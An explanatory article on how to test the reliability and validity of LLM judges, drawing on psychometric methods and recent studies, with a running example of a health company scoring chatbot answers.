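Many developers avoid collecting new ratings by testing judges on public sets of labeled answers. An early result from Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, encouraged this. GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The result helped make LLM judges popular, but GPT-4 is long out of date, and high agreement is less impressive if a much cruder method can achieve part of it.

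Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment on relevant and irrelevant edits, also examined five public label sets. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, which don't measure whether an answer is correct, and tested them on held-out examples. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The predictors identified the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.

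RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a surface cue can fail. According to Chen and colleagues, it limited the length of preferred answers to stop reward models from doing well just by favouring longer answers. But the preferred answer is now usually the shorter one, and a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench handles this better by including each pair at three levels of style, so a model can't do well by preferring one style.

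A judge that matches 67% of MT-Bench's votes might therefore have learned nothing about the content of answers. If it matches 80%, some of the agreement must come from something other than these surface features, but 80% still overstates how well the judge assesses content. Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting the surface predictor's agreement from the agreement that people reach, to measure how much room a label set leaves for a judge to do better than the surface predictor. For MT-Bench, if people agree about 80% of the time, the difference is roughly 13 percentage points. When people do no better than the surface predictor, a judge that matches them gives no evidence of reading for content.

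None of this proves that judges rely on length or formatting. The MT-Bench voters may have preferred longer answers because they were more complete, and Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people were voting for length itself. The cues also seem to differ between label sets. The researchers could test a predictor from one set on another in only two of 20 combinations, and in both it did much worse than on its own set.

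The danger is greatest when a developer labels answers according to how it produced them. For example, it might ask one model for careful answers and another for careless ones, then label every answer from the first model as better. If the first model also writes longer answers, length alone can predict the labels. Surface predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs in one such dataset, which some of the same researchers had built. The health company should run a similar check on its own labels before using them to test a judge, and record how it obtained each one.

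### Can a judge replace one human rater?

A company may only want to know whether a judge can do the work of one of its raters, not whether it measures quality perfectly. Agreement with the majority label doesn't answer this well because, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out, even a human rater wouldn't always agree with the majority.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposed comparing the judge with each rater in turn. For example, three doctors might rate the same 100 answers. The company sets aside one of them, Dr Lee, and checks whether the judge or Dr Lee comes closer to the other two doctors' ratings on each answer. Perhaps the judge does at least as well as Dr Lee on 80 answers, and Dr Lee does at least as well as the judge on 85, with ties counting for both. Dr Lee's average advantage is then 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05.

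Because a judge is cheaper than a doctor, the test lets it be slightly worse, by a margin called ε that the company chooses. The statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is Dr Lee's average advantage, s is the standard deviation of that advantage across answers (0.59 here) and n is the number of answers. With ε set at 0.1, t is −0.85, which is too weak to show that the judge is within the margin. With ε at 0.2, t is about −2.5, and the judge "wins" against Dr Lee. The company repeats the comparison for the other two doctors, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

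In this example, the same ratings lead to opposite conclusions depending on the margin ε, so the company should set ε before it sees the results. It should justify its choice by both the harm an extra mistake would cause and the money saved.

The test uses the other raters as its standard. If all three doctors learned the same outdated advice about fevers in babies, a judge that repeats it will do well, and a judge that follows newer guidance may fail. The result is also an average over the sampled answers, so a judge can pass while being much worse than the doctors at recognising emergencies. Passing shows that the judge is a reasonable substitute for one rater on this task, but not that it can replace a panel whose members correct each other's mistakes, or that its scores would make a good reward in training.

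The method also needs a representative set of answers that several people have each rated, which many companies don't have. *AltRA-Test* is an alternative for data without shared raters. It tests whether agreement among all the ratings, with the judge's included, is no worse than agreement among the people alone, within statistical limits. Companies can therefore use more of the data they already have, but the judge is still checked against human agreement.

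## How consistent are judges, and what do reliability statistics show?

Suppose the health company's judge scores an answer 7 out of 10. To see whether the score changes, the company can rerun the same prompt, reword the judge's instructions, use a different judge, or try a new version of the model when the supplier releases one. Researchers call all four "reliability" checks, but a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

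### Repeating the same prompt

Most judges give nearly the same verdicts when asked again. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, and ran the same comparisons at least three times for 16 of the judges. On MT-Bench, the judges' average self-agreement was 0.943, where 1 is perfect.

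High repeatability doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. The most repeatable judge, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B (0.992), also had the worst position bias. When it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and favored one position about 62% of the time.

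Norman and colleagues recommend running a judge at least three times, with caching turned off so that the service can't return a stored verdict, and presenting the answers in both orders. They also recommend testing it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which is based on preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which is based on correct answers.

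Another of their recommendations is to report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, judges that matched about 85% of the human labels had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if three labels are equally common, chance agreement is 33%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the percentage but apparently included when calculating kappa. A company should calculate both figures on the same cases.

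The company can also give the judge two identical answers. The correct verdict is then a tie, so no doctor is needed to supply it. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named after the current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They used two Qwen models as judges, each with a neutral prompt and a strict one that made ties easier to declare. None of the four combinations preferred either copy in 102 trials. This result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 2.9%, at 95% confidence.

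A judge that calls everything a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was better. The older Qwen model picked the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict prompt, mostly because its ties rose from one to 67 out of 204 comparisons.

Null tests can also mislead if they mix ordinary cases with odd ones. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. Pooling these results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, even though the judge made no mistakes on real text. In a larger test of 485 tasks, averaging hid a weakness instead. One judge passed both checks overall, but with the strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions.

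### Separating the sources of variation

In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues presented generalizability theory, a way to measure how much each source of variation, or facet, contributes to a set of scores. The researcher varies several facets at once, for example by having several judges score the same answers several times, and estimates the variance due to each facet and to combinations of facets.

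Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides a good example. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. He also had judges score 1,400 English essays, but this table covers only the Brazilian ones:

| Source | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | Some topics drew better essays |
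| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | Some essays on a topic are better than others |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | Some judges are harsher on everything |
| Judge × topic | 245 | 1.0% | Some judges are harsher on certain topics |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | Judges disagree about particular essays |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% | A judge changes its score when asked again |

If a school picks one of these judges at random and asks it once, the variances in the last four rows are all error. They add up to 9,641, which gives a standard deviation of about 98 points. Asking the same judge three times divides only the repetition variance by three, so the error falls only to 92 points. Asking three different judges once each divides all four variances by three, and the error falls to about 57 points. Psychologists call this kind of projection a decision study.

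The answer also depends on whether the school wants to rank the essays or use the scores themselves. If one judge scores every essay and the school only wants a ranking, the judge's overall harshness affects all the essays equally and can be ignored, which leaves an error of about 75 points for a single call. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines a reliability coefficient for each use in studies that vary the model and the prompt, a relative one for rankings and an absolute one for scores.

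Averaging judges' scores removes the differences between judges but not the errors they share. Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Brazilian essays lower than people had, and the average of all 12 would still be about 88 points below the human scores.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to a safety benchmark. To find what made the average safety score uncertain, Messing had three judges assess 141 model responses under five wordings of the judging prompt, with eight repetitions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Wording and repetition each accounted for less than 0.5%, but changes in wording affected the judges differently, which added 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, while adding two more wordings and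 eight repetitions would reduce it by only about another 5%.

Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem and can hide it. Messing simulated studies that used a single judge and a single wording to score comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average result across all his judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result of one arbitrary setup.

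### Why one judge cannot reveal its own reliability

Some older statistics need only a single set of scores and no correct labels, so a company with one judge and one prompt might use them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why these statistics can't establish how good the judge is.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so he knew the correct verdict for every claim. When he left a claim out, he often put in a similar sentence with a different meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent, and it returned a usable verdict on all ten claims for 180 of the answers.

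He then calculated KR-20, a coefficient from 1937 that measures internal consistency, or how far the items on a checklist go together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²).

Here K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers marked "present" on item j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

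KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would get almost the same value, so 0.52 is not a sign of a mediocre judge. The value is low because Zhu chose the claims in each answer at random, so an answer that contains one claim is only slightly more likely to contain another. The average correlation between items was 0.098, which is enough to produce a coefficient of about 0.52 with ten items.

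The two values matched so closely partly by luck, and with so few questions the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. If those errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which made the verdicts look more consistent. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in how many claims they contained.

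The same judge scored every answer with the same wording, so its errors can't be told apart from real differences among answers and items. Being too generous to one answer makes that answer look better, and being too generous on one item makes that item look easy. The judge's other errors look like ordinary variation in which answers satisfy which items. No formula can separate these explanations afterwards. The company needs either correct labels for some of the answers or scores from more than one judge or wording.

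Zhu found a similar problem with two statistics that look like measures of accuracy. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of answers. For the judge's verdicts, the dependability index, Φ(λ), was 0.600 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812. Both were lower for the error-free verdicts, at 0.543 and 0.781. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether decisions would hold up if the checklist had sampled different claims. That is useful for designing a checklist, but it doesn't show whether the judge applied this one correctly.

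He recommends four lines for any report on a judge:

1. Next to any reliability coefficient, describe the answers: how many there are, how many questions they come from, how many items the checklist has, how widely the correct total scores vary and how strongly the items correlate.
2. Give each coefficient's value on the correct verdicts beside its value on the judge's.
3. Call Φ(λ) a dependability coefficient, and don't compare it with an accuracy.
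4. Report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each checklist item, with intervals that allow for answers to the same question being related.

Only the error rates in the fourth line describe the judge directly, and they are the most useful. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite. The report should also count failures to answer. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as errors, the judge's accuracy at the pass mark drops from 92.8% to 79.5%.

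The study used one judge and fairly artificial answers, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere. Its argument about what the statistics can identify doesn't depend on those details.

### Varying the wording

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do vary the prompt. Item response theory, which many school tests use, estimates students' abilities and the properties of exam questions at the same time. Choi and colleagues treat each text or image that the judge scores as a student and each version of the judging prompt as an exam question. They model the probability that a text gets a score of at least k as

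P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

In this formula, θ is the text's quality according to the judge, βₖ is the quality at which the judge gives a score of k or higher half the time, and α is how sharply its scores respond to quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and βₖ, but θ stays the same. The versions differ only in typing errors, line breaks or a few synonyms, because the researchers regard a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument.

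They then calculate two figures. The first measures how much the spread of quality among texts with the same score changes between versions of the prompt, and they want it below 0.10. The second is marginal reliability, the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in the estimates, and they want it above 0.7. None of the seven models they tested met both standards for every quality it rated. For the fluency of summaries, the first figure was 0.06 for GPT-4o but 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

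Choi and colleagues write that low marginal reliability suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. For example, if the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.7 and the average uncertainty is 0.3, reliability is 0.70. If the same judge scores more uniform texts with the same uncertainty, and the variance halves to 0.35, reliability falls to 0.54.

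Two of Choi and colleagues' own results support him. All seven models had marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when they gave yes-or-no ratings of whether chatbot replies were understandable. It seems more likely that the task offered little to distinguish than that all seven models lacked the ability to judge. And when GPT-4o rated how natural the replies were, its reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 after the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, which can't have made the model more capable. Marginal reliability is still useful for checking whether a judge can separate a particular set of answers on a particular scale, but 0.7 is not a sensible pass mark for a model.

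Zhu proposes a more direct test, in which the judge scores the same answers under at least three full paraphrases of its instructions. This can show the effect of wording even for a judge that always gives the same verdict for the same prompt. But three paraphrases give only a rough estimate. In simulated studies of such a judge, the resulting reliability coefficient averaged 0.865 but mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

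### Harsh judges and lenient ones

Sunkavalli's 12 judges differed greatly in severity, a rater's general tendency to score low or high, when they scored the Brazilian essays. On a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. The usual test, correlation with human scores, can't detect this difference, because subtracting 200 points from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. By that test the judges were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

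Trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLM judges do. In each of Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scoring scale, while the 11 judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the human raters.

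Severity matters most when a score has to clear a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Sunkavalli tried to correct this with anchor essays, a fixed set of 100 that people had already scored. He measured the judge's average difference from the human scores on the anchors and adjusted its other scores by that amount. Wrong fails fell to 10% of essays, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of them.

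Anchors can correct a judge's general harshness but not its disagreements about particular essays. Across judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors and 160 with 100. In two of the four English sets, judges also marked strong essays down more than weak ones, which a single adjustment can't fix. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, because the Brazilian essays came from online correction services that released only one set of scores per essay.

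The wording of the instructions also affected severity. In Sunkavalli's study, paraphrasing the Portuguese instructions hardly changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient (rank correlation 0.89), but paraphrasing the English instructions changed it more (0.56).

Before collecting the data, he had also registered a prediction that severity would distort the choice of judge, so that correcting for it would change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal was only 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance could produce one of 0.107. The study could have missed smaller effects, but it gives no good reason to correct for severity when the only goal is to choose a judge.

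### Do more judges help?

Adding votes helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model for several verdicts on each pair of answers and took the majority. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the errors of repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. When errors correlate at ρ, n votes are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 1.3 at 0.68. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

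Disagreement among LLM judges is a poor guide to which cases people find hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compared the ratings that 17 open-weight models and human raters gave to 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. After the researchers adjusted for each summary's quality and each rater's severity, the summaries on which the models' ratings were still erratic hardly matched those on which people's were, with a correlation of 0.15. A company that sends an answer to a doctor only when its LLM judges disagree may miss many answers that doctors would disagree about.

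### When the supplier changes the judge

Usami and colleagues count a judge as new if any part of its setup changes, including the output settings, the program that extracts the verdict and the system that runs the model. Most companies use a judge through a supplier's service, so the supplier controls several of these parts.

Sunkavalli measured what happened to scores for the same Brazilian essays when a newer model replaced an older one:

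| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no pattern, even within one supplier's models. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students would have appeared to get much worse at writing. Agreement with people also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change.

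A newer judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on their difficult pairs rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 62% with the next smallest, but successive MiniMax releases did not differ significantly in any of nine tests.

Rescoring anchor essays can also reveal a version change. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that scores the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and tests whether the average has moved. It would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Correcting each version's scores against 100 human-scored anchors removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points for any single correction.

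An older version of a judge model may no longer be available when a company needs it. During Sunkavalli's study, the supplier cut off his access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the model had scored any of the English essays. Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks, so their high repeatability figures don't show whether a judge would give the same verdicts six months later.

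### Does hiring's reliability requirement transfer?

SIOP's requirement that AI-based hiring tests give consistent scores makes sense for judges too, and repeated checks are cheap: Sunkavalli made more than 110,000 calls for about $460. But each version of a judge needs its own evidence, as with hiring tests that vendors keep updating. The company should record the exact version and setup that the evidence covers, and treat the evidence as out of date when any part of that setup changes.

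What else the company needs depends on how it uses the scores. For a one-time ranking of two models, it can use the same judge for both and check that the ranking stays the same after a few rewordings and with a different judge. The judge's severity matters little here if it affects both models equally. If the company only releases models that score above 8, or tracks its assistant's scores from month to month, it also needs anchors, and it shouldn't compare scores from different versions of the judge until it has recalibrated them. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would protect the company from the supplier's changes, but not from its own changes to the prompt or software.

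For the health company, the anchors could be 100 answers that doctors have scored, including many about emergencies. The company should have the judge score them on the first day of use and save the results, because it may not be able to run that version after the supplier withdraws it.

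## Do judges respond to the quality they are meant to measure?

Suppose the health company's judge gives each answer separate, stable scores for accuracy and clarity. The company still doesn't know whether the accuracy score reflects accuracy. Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that a score correlates with other measures of the same quality, such as doctors' ratings of accuracy. Discriminant evidence shows that it correlates less with measures of different qualities, such as patients' ratings of clarity. Developers who report only a judge's agreement with people provide convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence.

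### Two qualities, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting convergent and discriminant evidence together in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several qualities (traits) by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. The table helps to show whether two scores correlate because they reflect the same quality or because they come from the same method.

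Here is an invented example, in which a judge and a group of people rate the same health answers:

| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity | People: accuracy | People: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accuracy | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| People: accuracy | 0.50 | 0.48 | (0.80) | |
| People: clarity | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how well each score correlates with a repeat of itself. The convergent evidence is the 0.50 for accuracy and the 0.47 for clarity. The company might be fairly satisfied if it looked only at these.

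Campbell and Fiske's main criteria, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists, go further than this. The correlation between two measures of the same quality should be higher than the correlations between different qualities, whether those qualities are measured by different methods or by the same method.

The judge barely meets the first requirement on accuracy (0.50 against 0.48) and fails it on clarity, because its clarity score correlates slightly more with people's accuracy ratings (0.48) than with their clarity ratings (0.47). It clearly fails the second requirement on both qualities, because its accuracy and clarity scores correlate with each other at 0.85.

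People's ratings of accuracy and clarity correlate at only 0.30, which suggests that the judge's correlation of 0.85 doesn't arise simply because accurate answers tend to be clear. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities adjusts for random error and gives 0.30/0.80 = 0.38 for people and 0.85/0.90 = 0.94 for the judge, so the judge is nearly giving the same score twice. A better judge's scores might correlate at 0.60 with people's ratings of the same quality, 0.20 with their ratings of the other quality, and 0.35 with each other.

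If the same doctor rates both qualities, a good impression of one may raise the doctor's rating of the other, so the company could ask different people to rate each quality.

### When five scores are really one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overlap in real judges. Four judges compared answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. They rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. The researchers call this factor collapse because the separate scores behave like a single factor.

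Factor collapse would undo much of the health company's job analysis, which gave four qualities weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10. If the judge's scores for those qualities have equal variance and all correlate with one another at 0.93, reversing the weights would produce totals that correlate with the original ones at 0.99.

Some of the overlap is probably real, since a strong model's answers tend to be both more correct and more complete. Feuer and colleagues didn't compare the judges' scores with people's ratings of the same five criteria, so half of Campbell and Fiske's matrix is missing.

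They also tested whether the judges followed their own rubric, by predicting each overall verdict from the five scores the judge had just given. The best formula left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. These judges are old now, and unexplained variance isn't always a fault. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge might properly give style more weight for a poem than for a proof, which a single formula would miss. But if the criteria are as interchangeable as the correlations suggest, changing their weights should make little difference and seems unlikely to account for 90% of the variance.

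Arena-Hard Auto's final ranking hides the problem because the benchmark first converts verdicts into chess-style ratings. After that conversion, the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variance.

Psychologists have long known that human raters show a related fault called halo, in which a general impression affects the scores they give for separate qualities. To measure it, Sunkavalli removed the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity from the scores, then correlated what remained across the five skills that the Brazilian exam assesses. The average correlation was 0.26 for the LLM judges and 0.15 for trained people rating English essays. The difference just exceeded the 0.10 margin he had registered in advance.

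However, that comparison mixed two languages and two sets of scoring criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher of the two human values on either set.

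Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The human raters' halo ranged from 0 to 0.26 when he analyzed them alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analyzed them with the judges, so the statistic depends heavily on which other raters are included. He acknowledges that he might not have run the second comparison if the first had favored the judges.

He found a cheap way to reduce halo, which was to score each skill in a separate call. Across six inexpensive judges, this lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The health company could do the same, but a judge that scored at random would also have little halo, so the company should check that each separate score still correlates with people's ratings of that quality. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores a great deal but kept the models in the same order.

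### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Convergent evidence is strongest when the two methods have little in common. Two chat models trained on much the same text and given the same prompt are barely different methods, so a high correlation between their scores may only show that they make the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much LLM judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

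All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%).

Kohli chose a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. Some items are harder for every judge, but he found that this explained only a small part of the shortfall. Either way, the models' agreement didn't show that they were applying the human standard.

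Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using different suppliers hardly helped, since errors correlated about as much between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40).

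Wrong labels could explain part of this result. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each of the three judges independently makes errors on 4% of pairs, all three will usually disagree with the wrong labels. They will then appear to be about 92% accurate, with errors that correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect on their ten weaker judges, but the effect is much larger when judges make few real mistakes. Someone would have to read the pairs that all three judges got "wrong" to check whether the labels are at fault. A few bad labels can't explain why the same judges' errors correlated at 0.60 on a safety dataset where they were only 71% accurate.

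Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly favored the labeled answers. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant result in 79% of samples, while one that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations did better than any of its members, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a family helped more than adding a prompt.

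Using a judge with a different design may not provide a more independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, on rubrics from seven public benchmarks. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the four judges agreed with each other more than with people. For ratings of chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, for example, average agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more.

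The researchers then compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same cases. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected share was 50%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct label. Shared harshness therefore can't account for all of the repetition. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, against an expected 47.9%.

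Rao and Callison-Burch can't say why. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out, and most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The models may also have learned from similar data. For instance, the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the training examples.

If missing conventions are the cause, a clearer rubric might help, but only if people supply those conventions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The health company should therefore send doctors some of the answers on which all its judges agreed.

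### What position and length tests establish

The company can also test a judge by changing something that shouldn't matter. A position test swaps the order of two answers. If the judge then prefers the other answer, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the test can reveal errors even when nobody knows which answer is better. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order in their set of difficult pairs changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. A length test adds words that carry no information. Adding the same harmless filler text affected 54.7% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 13% of those from the MiniMax models.

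A judge that fails either of these tests has a fault, but passing both is weak evidence that it measures the right quality. For example, a judge that always prefers the answer with more bullet points would pass both, because neither swapping the answers nor adding plain sentences changes the number of bullet points.

Length tests are also hard to design, because padding a sentence can change its claim. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In 67% of the first batch of 46, most annotators thought the padding had changed how far the claim went. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes the claim. The researchers eventually dropped both edits that lengthened sentences.

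### Edits that should change the verdict

A valid judge, Chen and colleagues argue, must pass both halves of their experiment on overstated scientific claims: its verdict should survive irrelevant edits and change after relevant ones. They define a measure for each half:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit

R = the probability that the verdict changes after a relevant edit

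Position and length tests measure only S. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, but S and R average 0.5 for each, so the researchers recommend always reporting S and R separately.

To make the edits, one model rewrote the sentences and a model from another family checked that the facts hadn't changed. Three people then compared all 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. A majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 relevant edits. The researchers removed the lengthened sentences and a few others from the 190 irrelevant edits, which left 96.

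Seven judges from other model families then scored the sentences, which came from four domains. A judge can raise R at the expense of S by changing its verdict more readily, so Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. The judges' average S was 0.945 and their average R was 0.319. They reacted to relevant edits far more often than to irrelevant ones, so they were somewhat sensitive to the quality, but R varied widely, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

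The judges missed some kinds of overclaiming more than others. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, such as changing "some patients" to "all patients", while strength edits made it more certain about the same cases, such as changing "may help" to "helps". All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, though one by only 0.003, and average R was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. Removing a hedge such as "may" was the hardest change to detect, with an R of 0.210. A health judge with this weakness would often miss an answer that presents a possible benefit as certain.

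The division between changes in strength and changes in scope doesn't fit the results perfectly. Judges noticed the removal of a condition, which counts as a change in strength, more often than they noticed two of the four kinds of scope edit. The researchers afterwards tried another way of grouping the edits, which fitted the results slightly better.

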